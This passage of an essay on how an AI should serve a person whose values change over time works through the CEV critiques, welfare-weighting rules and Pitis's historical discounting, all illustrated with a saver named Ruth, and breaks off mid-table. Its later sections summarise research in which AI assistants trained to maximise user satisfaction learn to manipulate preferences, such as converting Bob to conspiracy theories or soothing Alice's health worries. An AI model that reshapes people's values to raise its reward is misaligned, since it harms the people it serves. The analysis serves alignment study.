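All these methods assume that an extrapolated Ruth still speaks for Ruth. Kruel doubts this in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about patterns on a grid. With a different education, the hunter might have become the scientist. Kruel takes this to show that people's values depend on their circumstances, not that the hunter really wants to do mathematics. He thinks that teaching someone enough will replace his goals along with his mistakes. For example, a man who learns to reason well to feed his tribe may end up wanting to abolish poverty somewhere he had never heard of.

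One reply is that the AI should ask the extrapolated person what the present one should want, just as someone can recommend a film she has no desire to see again. This works for goals that disappear once achieved, but it is less helpful when the advisor's values have changed, since the scientist may sincerely advise the hunter to take up mathematics. Another reply is that the change is smaller than it looks, because the scientist probably wants an interesting puzzle or the respect of colleagues, and the hunter wants similar things.

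Kruel's critics also discuss whether later approval is enough. One imagines giving dogs a paradise in which humans have removed the dogs' urge to dominate each other, and supposes that the dogs wouldn't complain. Another warns against treating "would not complain" as if it meant "would willingly choose". Ruth could be happy in the order and still have had good reason at 40 not to want that happiness.

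Extrapolation may also make Ruth's selves disagree more. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Armstrong notes that a Marxist and a fundamentalist Christian may behave much alike in everyday life but would redesign the universe in very different ways. He argues that the more an AI extrapolates, the more it relies on the ideals people disagree about most. He suggests finding a coherent volition first and only then extrapolating it. For Ruth, the AI would start from what she wants at both 40 and 70, such as food, medical care and not being cheated, and then ask what better information would add. If it extrapolates each self first, it may have to reconcile a mystic with a committed sceptic.

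A commenter who defended CEV replied that the AI would correct people's expectations about particular actions, so grand ideals would matter only where they affected concrete situations someone would live through. The commenter admitted not having formulated the issue explicitly when the proposal was new, and was still unsure how to balance what people say against their urges. Under a test that came out of the same discussion, a desire is addictive if an earlier self would want it removed and the person would be glad afterwards that it was gone. The test works well for heroin, but it could also classify a sincere conversion as an addiction, because Ruth at 40 would want her later faith removed and might be glad once it was gone.

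In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how anyone could tell a good extrapolation from a bad one. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't explain to ordinary people. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. The enlarged version may have seen something precious, or he may have become alien despite his human origins. More information created their disagreement, so still more is unlikely to resolve it.

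A smaller example raises the same problem for Ruth. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterward she would think it had opened her eyes. Asking whether a method of persuasion could convince her of anything, whatever the content, may not show whether it is brainwashing. People grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few regard that as brainwashing, while the novel might work only because of what it says.

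The AI can't choose the method of extrapolation Ruth would approve of after extrapolation, because it would already need a method to find out which one that is. If it uses the method she approves of now, it keeps any mistakes in her present view of good reasoning. Full information is the most tempting standard that doesn't depend on her attitudes. It would correct her mistakes about how to get what she wants, but Carlsmith argues that extrapolation usually has to turn a muddled person into one with coherent values, which is harder. He concludes that a person's hypothetical selves have no authority over her unless she chooses to give it to them, and that to some extent she has to decide who to become. That suits someone making up her own mind, but Ruth will make one decision at 40 and another at 70, and Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't settle which one an AI should respect.

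The result may therefore depend on the path. Ruth may find the nuns foolish if she reads the egoist novel before meeting them, or find the novel cold if she meets them first. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting designs might lead to different stable endpoints, and is content with any of them as long as people end up in a good place to live. His idea of spread offers a partial remedy. The AI can extrapolate Ruth along many paths and act only where most of the resulting versions agree. If 95 out of 100 versions want her to have enough for a home and medical care, and they split evenly over the order, the AI should protect the money for the home and leave the question of the order to her. Ruth can put off that question for thirty years, but the AI has to do something with the $5,000 now. Keeping it in the fund would leave both lives open to her at 70, but she would miss the holiday she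 will want at 41.

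## How to set the weights and combine the selves

Whether leaving both lives open justifies missing the holiday depends on how much Ruth at 41 counts compared with Ruth at 70. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding this. Most sound reasonable, so it helps to apply them to the saver in the three-period example. She has 300 to spend and halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. If nobody intervenes, she spends 150, then 100, then 50.

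### The rules and who defends them

The simplest rule is to let the present self decide. Parfit's case for acting on the values one has now supports it, and so does the habit among economists of inferring what is good for people from what they choose. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, offer a less obvious defence. Suppose Ruth wins a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks. Next week she will care about the trip too, so her well-being next week partly depends on it. If she cares today about her well-being next week, the trip matters to her both for itself and through the self who is waiting for it. Galperti and Strulovici prove that someone who looks beyond the immediate future in this way must be inconsistent over time, and that the present-bias formula describes one such person. The first self's utility in the savings example equals

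U₁ = u₁ + ½U₂ + ¼U₃,

where u₁ is her enjoyment in the first period, and U₂ and U₃ are the total utilities of the second and third selves. Since U₂ is u₂ + ½u₃ and U₃ is u₃, this adds up to u₁ + ½u₂ + ½u₃, which is the formula she started with. So the first self can say that she already takes the other two into account. But the half and the quarter come from her own preferences, and the other two might reasonably want more.

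Many behavioural economists prefer to let a planning self decide, meaning the person as she was before any of the spending began. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) names Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin as the best-known users of this standard. Its appeal is that it helps people reach goals they set before temptation got in the way. Unlike the first self, who already has money in her hand, the planning self has all three periods ahead of her, so she applies the factor of 0.5 to each and wants to spend 100 in each.

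A third possibility is to count every self equally. In *The social discount rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) argue that people may come to regret how much they spent when they were younger, and that policymakers should therefore be more patient than private citizens. They say private choices produce the most short-sighted of the outcomes in which no self can gain without another losing. Caliendo and Findley describe Caplin and Leahy's standard as the sum of how good the whole life looks from each date, with every date weighted equally.

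In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of his book, Pettigrew rejects both equal weights and rule by the present self. He thinks of a person as a collective, with the present self temporarily in charge. Future selves have a claim on her because her decisions affect them. Past selves may have one too, if they made sacrifices that put her where she is. She may give her own values "a bit more weight", but Pettigrew doesn't think morality fixes the exact figures.

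Small differences in the weights can change the decision. Suppose Ruth at 40 rates adopting a child 3 and staying childless 6. If she adopts, she will come to rate being a parent 9, and if she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. With a weight of 0.55 on her present self and 0.45 on her later self, adopting scores 5.7 and staying childless scores 6. But Ruth at 30 turned down a better job so that she could live near good schools, and she would have rated adopting 8 and staying childless 3. Including that earlier self with a weight of 0.1, alongside 0.5 for the present self and 0.4 for the later one, reverses the result, with adopting at 5.9 and staying childless at 5.7.

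Gratitude also matters in the case of the religious order. Ruth at 40 went without a holiday to build up the fund, so Ruth at 70 may owe her something when she decides what to do with it. That is a reason to consider the younger Ruth's objection, though someone who accepts a gift doesn't usually have to let the giver control how she spends it.

A designer could turn Parfit's discount into weights by giving each past or future self more say the more closely connected she is to the self who is choosing. But this gives the least say to whichever self disagrees most. If Ruth chooses at 40, the nun would hardly count, and if she chooses at 70, her younger self would hardly count. The rule would therefore mostly repeat the present self's verdict in the cases where the selves need a way to settle their disagreement. Mitrouchev and Buonomo suggest that a theory of what makes someone persist as the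 same person can help economists who ask which self has authority. The help may be limited, since two people can agree that Ruth at 75 is the same person as Ruth at 40 and still disagree about how much weight to give her.

The last rule changes the weights as time passes. In an online discussion of CEV in about 2010, one commenter observed that people's values seem to contain a "now pointer", so two people may both care most about the present but mean different centuries. The commenter proposed that in 2100 an AI should mainly serve people alive in 2100. It would give some weight to 2110, because those people will care about it, and very little to 2200, which will get more weight as it approaches. Applied to one life, the rule has the AI mainly serve Ruth at 40 while she is 40, and Ruth the nun once she has become one.

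Another participant replied that an AI needs no built-in discount. A chess computer programmed only to win doesn't use its first move to work out which pawns to promote, because it can't usefully plan that far ahead. The participant argued that an AI would neglect the distant future for the same reason, and could judge for itself how far ahead to plan. One response was that someone still has to say whether saving three lives today is better than saving four in fifty years. The chess argument does remove one bad reason for a discount, since an AI that can estimate uncertainty doesn't need a fixed rate to stand in for it, but it doesn't help with conflicting values. Even if the AI could predict with certainty that Ruth will join the order, that prediction wouldn't settle whether to start saving now for the nun she will become.

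Weights that move with the calendar also differ from a discount that always counts from the same date. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that a discount by date favours older people over younger people who are already alive. At 3 per cent a year, someone born 25 years after Ruth would get about 0.48 times Ruth's weight for the same pleasure at the same age. If the AI moves its starting date forward every year, the younger person's fifties will count in full when they arrive, but by then the AI may have spent some of the money that would have paid for them.

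### The rules applied to the saver

To combine the selves, the AI adds up the value that they put on each period, after multiplying each self's values by her weight. If the totals are a₁, a₂ and a₃, it maximises

a₁ ln c₁ + a₂ ln c₂ + a₃ ln c₃.

By the same reasoning as in the saver's own plan, the AI divides the 300 in proportion to the totals. Suppose first that each self values her own period at 1, later periods at 0.5 and past periods at 0, and that every self has the same weight:

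| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second self | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third self | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The totals add up to 4.5, so the AI spends 66.7, 100 and 133.3 in the three periods. Although each self is biased toward the present, the AI spends twice as much in the last period as in the first, because all three selves care about the last period and only one cares about the first.

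To spend the same amount in each period, the AI has to give later selves less weight. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the total for the first period is 1. The total for the second is ½ from the first self plus ½ from the second. The total for the third is ½ from the first self, ¼ from the second (half of her ½) and ¼ from the third. Each total is 1, so the AI spends 100 in each period. In general, each self's weight must be 1 − β times the weight of the one before. If β were 0.9, the weights would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Later selves need less weight when the selves are less biased, because the first self already gives later periods nearly full value.

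So an AI can discount the preferences of later selves heavily and still be neutral about when benefits come, though a critic who saw only the weights 1, ½ and ¼ might accuse it of neglecting Ruth's old age. In Galperti and Strulovici's version of her utility, Ruth's first self gives the later selves the same weights of ½ and ¼ but adds her own enjoyment at full value, which is why she would spend 150 now. The AI instead adds the first self's whole utility, which includes her concern for later periods.

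The result also depends on how much the selves care about the past. If each self values past periods at 0.5, like future ones, every period gets 1 from its own self and 0.5 from each of the other two, for a total of 2. With equal weights, the AI then spends 100 in each period. If the selves value past periods in full, the totals are 3, 2.5 and 2, and the AI spends 120, 100 and 80. Under equal weighting, first-period spending can therefore range from 66.7 to 120, depending only on how much the selves value the past.

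The figure is very hard to find out. Ruth's choices show how she trades this year against next year, but she can't now change what she spent last year. An AI could ask her how glad she is of a holiday she took ten years ago, though her answer may reflect how well she remembers it.

This comparison of the plans uses invented connectedness figures of 0.9 and 0.8, which give totals of 1, 1.4 and 1.75. Under the calendar rule, the AI gives the living self a weight of 1, the next self ¼ and the one after that ¹⁄₁₆, and recalculates the weights each period.

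| Rule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each self decides in turn | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| First self decides and binds the others | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Planning self decides | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, past valued at 0 | 66.7 | 100 | 133.3 |
| Equal weights, past valued at 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, past valued at 1 | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Weights 1, ½, ¼, past valued at 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
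| Connectedness weights 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 72.3 | 101.2 | 126.5 |
| Calendar weights | 123.1 | 101.1 | 75.8 |

An AI that serves whichever self is present makes the same choices the saver makes without it. Weights based on connectedness between selves are nearly equal, because people usually change little from one period to the next. These weights would have to halve each period to produce an even split.

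The table fits Caplin and Leahy's claim that private choices are the most short-sighted. The first self would spend 150 straight away, and giving the later selves any weight reduces that amount. But their claim is about people whose choices can't be improved for one self without harming another, and the choices of the saver who spends 150, 100 and 50 can be improved in that way.

### Improvements that every self accepts

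No set of weights would lead the AI to choose the actual path of 150, 100 and 50, which is why all three selves could gain when the first gave up 10 to the third. The AI would spend 150 in the first period only if it ignored the later selves completely, and it would then split the remaining 150 evenly, as the first self prefers.

The first self would do even better by giving up 16.7, which makes the plan 133.3, 100 and 66.7. She values her own period twice as much as the third, so this is exactly how she would want to divide the 200 that the second self doesn't spend. The next table gives the utility of several plans when past periods count for nothing. Its figures are comparable only within a column.

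| Plan | First self | Second self | Third self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 100, 50 (actual) | 9.269 | 6.561 | 3.912 |
| 133.3, 100, 66.7 | 9.295 | 6.705 | 4.200 |
| 125, 87.5, 87.5 | 9.300 | 6.707 | 4.472 |
| 150, 75, 75 | 9.328 | 6.476 | 4.317 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 9.210 | 6.908 | 4.605 |

An AI could recommend the second plan without setting any weights or knowing how much the selves care about the past. The second self might regret that the first spent 16.7 less, but even if she values past periods as highly as her own, the extra money for the third period more than makes up for it.

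This transfer needs a lock, as the smaller one did, because the second self would otherwise spend 111.1. She will want to open the lock and take 11.1 for herself, even though the arrangement leaves her better off than she would have been without it. So if Ruth at 41 begs the AI to release the fund, her request doesn't show that the fund has harmed her.

Splitting the money 125, 87.5 and 87.5 is better again for all three selves, though only slightly for the first two. After that, agreement runs out. Among plans that spend equal amounts in the last two periods, every self prefers the plan to the actual path if the first period gets between about 114 and 141. Within that range, moving money out of the first period helps the later selves and hurts the first one, so the AI needs weights to choose a point. (The calendar weights, which give 123.1, 101.1 and 75.8, also happen to leave all three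 selves better off than the actual path.)

Spending 100 in every period falls outside the range, because it leaves the first self worse off. An AI that imposed it would need an argument that the later selves' gains matter more.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) build a general standard around this sort of caution in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They treat one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They describe this as the most discerning standard that never overrules choice. An AI that followed it would not overrule any of Ruth's selves, but it would often have no advice for her. For example, if she would choose the fund in January and the holiday in December, the standard doesn't rank them.

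### Serving a self who no longer exists

In a 2004 article that Caliendo and Findley quote, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object that letting the planning self decide has a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". By the time the saver reaches the second period, the self who wanted 100 in each period no longer exists, so nobody prefers her plan and it isn't clear why anyone should enforce it.

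In an earlier draft, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer make a related complaint about evidence. An economist who uses the planning self's preferences may conclude that a higher cigarette tax would benefit smokers, even if smokers would never choose it. Smokers' votes against the tax wouldn't count as evidence against the economist's model. Gul and Pesendorfer want a theory in which such votes would show that the model was wrong.

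They therefore replace the quarrelling selves with one person who dislikes temptation. In their model, u measures how good an option is for her when it is the only one she has, and v measures how tempting it is. She values a set of options at

(the highest u + v in the set) − (the highest v in the set).

Suppose keeping the fund has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while the holiday has a u of 6 and a v of 3. With the fund locked, Ruth's situation is worth 10. If she can also choose the holiday, she still keeps the fund, because 10 is more than 6 + 3, but resisting the holiday reduces the value of her situation to 10 − 3, or 7. If the holiday has a v of 5, she takes it, and her situation is worth 11 − 5, or 6. She would like a lock in both cases, and the AI can respect that wish without deciding which self to serve, because she has only one set of preferences.

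This works well for Ruth's holiday if she knows how tempting it will be. If she underestimates the temptation, as many of John's savers in the Philippines seem to have done, she may refuse a lock that would have helped her, and her refusal will count as correct under a theory that takes her choices at face value. The AI also can't use the model to determine whether Ruth is one tempted person or several selves in dispute, because Gul and Pesendorfer show that in problems with a limited number of choices, the model can reproduce the behaviour of someone with changing preferences. A single u can't represent both Ruth at 40 and the nun, who doesn't regard giving to the order as a temptation.

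Caliendo and Findley answer the objection on behalf of the planning self. They find that later selves often wouldn't be worse off under her plan. Their simplest example is a tree that produces a piece of fruit in every period except the last. A ripe piece is worth 1, but the owner can eat it unripe one period earlier, when it is worth 0.5. She multiplies the value of anything eaten in a later period by 0.4. With a single piece of fruit, she prefers to eat it now, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. With two pieces, if she and her next self both eat the fruit unripe, the total is worth 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.7, to her. If both wait, it is worth 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. So she would give up her own early fruit if her next self did the same.

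With more periods, the first self makes the same single sacrifice and gains from the patience of more later selves. In this example, only she might object, since every later self prefers a life of ripe fruit. The number of periods needed depends on how tempting the unripe fruit is. If the ripe fruit were only a third better than the unripe, the owner would need six periods instead of three.

Caliendo and Findley then apply the argument to spending a fixed sum. With logarithmic utility and a β of 0.5, the planning self's even split leaves every self better off than the actual path if there are at least four periods. The saver has three, so she falls one period short. If she had 400 for four periods, she would spend 160, 120, 80 and 40, which gives her first self a utility of 11.504. Spending 100 in each period gives the first self 11.513, and the other three gain much more. The threshold rises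 to eight periods if the selves value past spending in full, because the later selves then also enjoy remembering the early extravagance.

Caliendo and Findley's claim has become more modest over time. Their slides from May 2014 model a saver who keeps making and breaking plans throughout her life. The planning self's path was better for every self, however much weight the selves gave to the past. When they gave it none, following that path closed between 6 and 100 per cent of the gap between what a self got and what she would ideally have wanted. But a saver who replans continuously has an unlimited number of selves, so the model can't show the threshold. The version published in 2019 concludes that harm to later selves may be a serious worry mainly when there are very few choices.

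That is a good answer for Ruth's saving decisions. She makes one every year between 40 and 75, so she is probably well past the threshold, and at 41 she could support an arrangement that binds her along with 34 other selves. But she decides about the religious order only once or twice, and her selves disagree about what the money is for, so there may be no series of sacrifices to trade. Caliendo and Findley also compare the planning self's path only with the actual one. Even in the four-period case, other plans would make every self better off than the actual path does, so their result doesn't explain why the AI should choose the planning self's favourite.

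### Comparing one self's wishes with another's

All the weighted plans assume that a unit of value means the same thing for every self, and, as with the ideal advisors, the selves' behaviour cannot confirm this. If the AI doubled all the third self's values, she would make the same choices, but her period's total would rise from 2 to 3, and the plan would become 54.5, 81.8 and 163.6. Doubling her weight would have the same effect, so a weight has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a scale for each self's values.

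One possible solution is to give every self the same total amount of value to distribute. The first self's values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The second self's 1 and 0.5 become two thirds and one third. The third self values only her own period, so her 1 stays the same. The totals for the three periods are now 0.5, 0.917 and 1.583. Equal weights then give a plan of 50, 91.7 and 158.3, which leaves the first self with a third of the 150 she started with.

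This method favors the third self, even though it looks fair to give every self the same total weight. She cares only about her own period, so she puts all her weight there, while the first self divides hers among three periods and has less left for her own. If the selves valued past periods at 0.5, each self's values would add up to 2, and the method would change nothing. So how much money the saver has in old age could depend heavily on how her last self feels about a past she can't alter.

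An AI could make some comparisons more confidently than others. Ruth at 41 and Ruth at 42 have nearly the same body and tastes, so a hot meal is probably worth about as much to each. It is harder to compare Ruth's love of independence at 40 with the nun's love of obedience at 70. Intensity of feeling isn't an obvious common measure, since a person may hold a conviction calmly and still care about it more than anything else.

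Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, consider an AI that serves several people whose satisfaction changes over time. In their example, it books restaurants for five friends. One way to score its work is to count, after every ten dinners, how often each friend has been to their preferred kind of restaurant so far, and then multiply all the counts together. This treats a friend after ten dinners and the same friend after twenty as separate individuals. Klassen and colleagues note that the AI could instead combine each friend's counts over time first, and then combine the results across friends.

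Multiplying the selves' scores avoids part of the problem with scales. Suppose one plan gives Ruth at 40 a score of 8 and Ruth at 70 a score of 2, while another gives each of them 5. The products are 16 and 25, so the second plan wins. It still wins if the AI makes every score for Ruth at 70 ten times larger, because the products become 160 and 250. But if the AI instead adds 10 to each score for Ruth at 70, the products are 96 and 75, and the first plan wins. Zero visits is a natural zero point for restaurants, but for a whole life the AI would have to decide what counts as zero for a nun, and that decision could settle the result just as a choice of scale does.

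### Combining different discount rates

So far the saver's selves have all had the same β, but people may become more patient with age, or have a cautious side and an impulsive side at the same time. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective dynamic choice*, consider people who discount at constant but different rates and must all share the same stream of consumption. They prove that any method of combining these people's preferences must be inconsistent over time if it never rejects a change that everyone prefers and gives nobody complete control.

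For example, suppose a patient side of Ruth multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 for each year of delay, an impatient side multiplies it by 0.5, and the AI averages the two results. The average weight is 0.7 for a benefit one year away, 0.53 for two years and 0.427 for three. The first year of delay cuts the weight by 30 per cent, the second by about 24 per cent and the third by about 19 per cent. The impatient side gives distant years very little weight, so the patient side increasingly determines how the AI compares them.

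The average therefore shows present bias. Between 10 now and 13 in a year, the 10 has the higher average value, because 13 × 0.7 is 9.1. If both are delayed by two more years, the 13 has the higher value, by 5.55 to 5.3. Neither side of Ruth would ever reverse such a choice. In their earlier *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" that have different discount rates must be inconsistent. If that describes Ruth, her plans may fail because the compromise between her two sides is unstable, without either side having lapsed.

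People do much the same when they decide for others. In laboratory experiments that Jackson and Yariv reported in 2011, three quarters of the participants who acted as "social planners" were present-biased, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. So an AI that learned to compromise by copying human planners would probably also learn to reverse its plans.

The AI could avoid this inconsistency if it stopped taking a fresh average every year. After one year, it could instead multiply the patient side's weight by 0.9 and the impatient side's by 0.5, and carry on with the plan it made at the start. But its decisions would then depend on when it started as well as on Ruth's present situation.

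### Why the AI has to remember

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that a machine has no other way to remain consistent. In reinforcement learning, designers train a system to collect as much reward as it can, and usually make the reward depend only on the current situation and what the system does in it. They call such a reward Markovian. Pitis illustrates the difficulty with a procrastinator who has to choose between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5 a day, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two gives these values:

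| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the sums are the same, so the best plan is again to play for a day and then start work. The procrastinator therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four.

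To stop putting off work, the agent must remember that it has already played. Pitis handles this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor as days pass. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working from today is worth 2.7, so the agent starts work. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

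The theorem is more general. Pitis assumes that each objective, and the combination of them, obeys the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. The combination must also be consistent over time, rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and depend on every objective. If the discount factors can differ, no reward that depends only on the current situation meets all these conditions. Pitis doesn't claim to have solved the problem of comparison. He considers how to choose an overall discount factor and how to compare values in different situations to be normative questions, and he warns researchers against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

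An AI can have a similar problem if it ignores Ruth's past selves. Suppose it gives the saver's three selves equal weight and plans to spend 66.7, 100 and 133.3. In the second period it accepts Gul and Pesendorfer's point that the first self no longer exists, and drops her from the calculation. The remaining totals are 1 for the second period and 1.5 for the third, so it now divides the remaining money into 93.3 and 140. The AI has broken its plan, although none of the selves has changed her mind. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼ this doesn't happen, because the second and third periods have equal totals with or without the first self.

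Perfect memory also has a drawback. If the AI never departs from the plan that was best on the first day, Ruth's first-day self controls the AI permanently. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship. Giving every later self a fixed positive weight doesn't solve the problem when the future is endless, because some finite group of early selves still decides everything.

Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which the AI lets the influence of old preferences fade. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of that influence the AI keeps at each step. In his example, the procrastinator gradually comes, over ten steps, to value an occasional day of play. If η is 1, the agent plays once and works forever, which the first self values at 3.200. If η is 0, each self acts alone and the agent plays for the first five steps, which the first self values at 2.635. If η is 0.9, the agent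 plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, as its later selves would like. The first self values this at 3.105, or 97 per cent of her maximum.

This is an attractive compromise for Ruth because it treats the holiday and the religious order differently. Suppose the AI keeps 0.9 of the old weight each year. When Ruth asks for the holiday at 41, the preferences she had at 40 still have 90 per cent of their influence, so the AI probably keeps the fund shut. When she wants to give the money to the order at 70, they have about 4 per cent, and the AI will do as she asks. But the rule depends only on how much time has passed, not on why she changed. A sincere conversion at 41 would meet as much resistance as a whim, and if a swindler won her over at 45, by 75 the AI would be acting almost entirely on the preferences he gave her.

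## When the AI can change what the later self will want

The AI could do to Ruth what the swindler did, even if nobody designed it to deceive her. If its goal is to satisfy Ruth at 75, it can either give her what she wants at that age or influence her to want less. It might send her cheerful articles about simple living throughout her sixties, so that by 75 a small flat and a library card are enough to please her. Weighting each self's preferences, as in the savings example, doesn't prevent this, because that method treats the preferences as already fixed.

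### Alice and the fast food

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between Alice's earlier and later selves, as Ruth's AI does when Ruth asks for the holiday.

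The case is worse if developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learns that calming her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request, calms her worries and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but this would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

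Asking Alice whether she is happy wouldn't reveal a problem. She will still want fast food next month, and in a year she still won't regret it. By the tests that separate a lapse from a lasting change, her values have changed. If the assistant had calmed her worries with falsehoods, better information might bring them back. But if it told her only the truth, and she still knows the risks but minds them less, the only thing wrong is how she came to mind them less.

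### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, designers specify the possible states of the world, the AI's possible actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the AI. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

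Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps taken when the person is in a different state of mind. Ruth at 40 and the nun can therefore each have a view about what the AI should do for the other. A policy specifies what the AI does in every situation. It is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could come to have.

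Their main example is Bob. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which make him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original outlook or returns him to it. The two Bobs score a single step as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he somehow became a believer, while the converted Bob wants the AI always to show it to him. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

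Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, with each step scored by the values he holds at that step. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his original values and dislikes it. Each later exposure scores 100 by the converted Bob's values. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, conversion scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten the scores are 800 and 100. If the AI plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is therefore to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted.

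Weighing the two Bobs' preferences against each other doesn't reliably protect the original Bob. If each Bob scores all ten steps and their scores count equally, conversion totals 0 (−1,000 from one and 1,000 from the other) and doing nothing totals −900, so conversion wins. The original Bob needs about 65 per cent of the weight to prevent his own conversion, and the converted Bob who would otherwise outvote him exists only if the AI creates him.

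It also doesn't help for the original Bob to object more strongly. He could claim to lose 1,000 from the first exposure instead of 100, which would make conversion a bad plan over ten steps. But the converted Bob could then claim to gain 200 a step, which would make it a good plan again. Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which an AI overrules both selves, in answer to the objection that Bob really is better off as a believer if the scores are accurate. At first, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores everything 20 higher, so doing nothing gets 25 and influence gets 20. Both selves would rather the AI never influenced her. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing totals 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping totals 185. The AI therefore influences her, because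 her influenced self gives higher scores.

A person who believes the marks measure happiness may accept even that, since someone who enjoys everything more has a happier life. It is harder to accept if the AI has learned the marks from clicks or ratings, because it can't tell whether the person enjoys things more or just marks them more generously.

Another example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. When she has energy, she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and that nobody should convert Bob, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not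 provide the right answer.

Extrapolated volition can use information that the scores leave out. If the conspiracy theories are false, a Bob who knew more wouldn't believe them, so the AI can set aside the converted Bob's wishes for the same reason it sets aside Fred's request for box A. But when Diana is tired, she may not be wrong about any fact. To side with the energetic Diana, the AI has to know that she wishes she were more active, and she may wish this only when she has energy.

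### The reluctant poet

If the danger comes from later preferences, the AI could avoid it by serving only the preferences the person has when it starts. This would protect the original Bob, but it could also lead the AI to change someone in a way he will later object to, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him to write, but once he is a poet he will hate it.

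An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Every step is worth −10 by the values he then has. The assistant isn't trying to change his values and gains nothing from the change, but the life he originally wanted turns him into someone who doesn't want it. Carroll and colleagues note that his later misery could be arbitrarily great without changing what the assistant does, because the assistant gives it no weight.

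Parfit's argument for acting on present values would allow Derek to choose poetry for himself, and plenty of people take up hard vocations knowing they will suffer. The argument gives much less support to the assistant, because Derek could stop writing when his values changed, but the assistant would keep pushing him.

The same objective can also prevent healthy change. If the AI first meets Bob after his conversion, it will keep him a believer, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. In another example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences while he approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot encourages those patterns. Regularly asking for updated preferences may not help, because a person who is stuck may sincerely ask to stay as he is.

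A cooking game illustrates both failures. A person and a robot make soup together, and each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person comes to enjoy whichever job she does. Suppose she starts out enjoying only carrying plates. A robot that maximises her satisfaction at each moment has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions, because she will then enjoy carrying three onions per soup instead of one plate. A robot that serves only her initial preferences has a reason to keep her away from onions, even when carrying one would help, in case she starts to like it.

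### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the AI. The objectives differ in whose reward function scores each step and in whether the AI may change the person at all.

| Objective | Whose preferences it serves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as she is then | Converts Bob, because his new self is easier to please |
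| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Gives the AI every reason to shape the last self, and converts Bob even if there is only one step |
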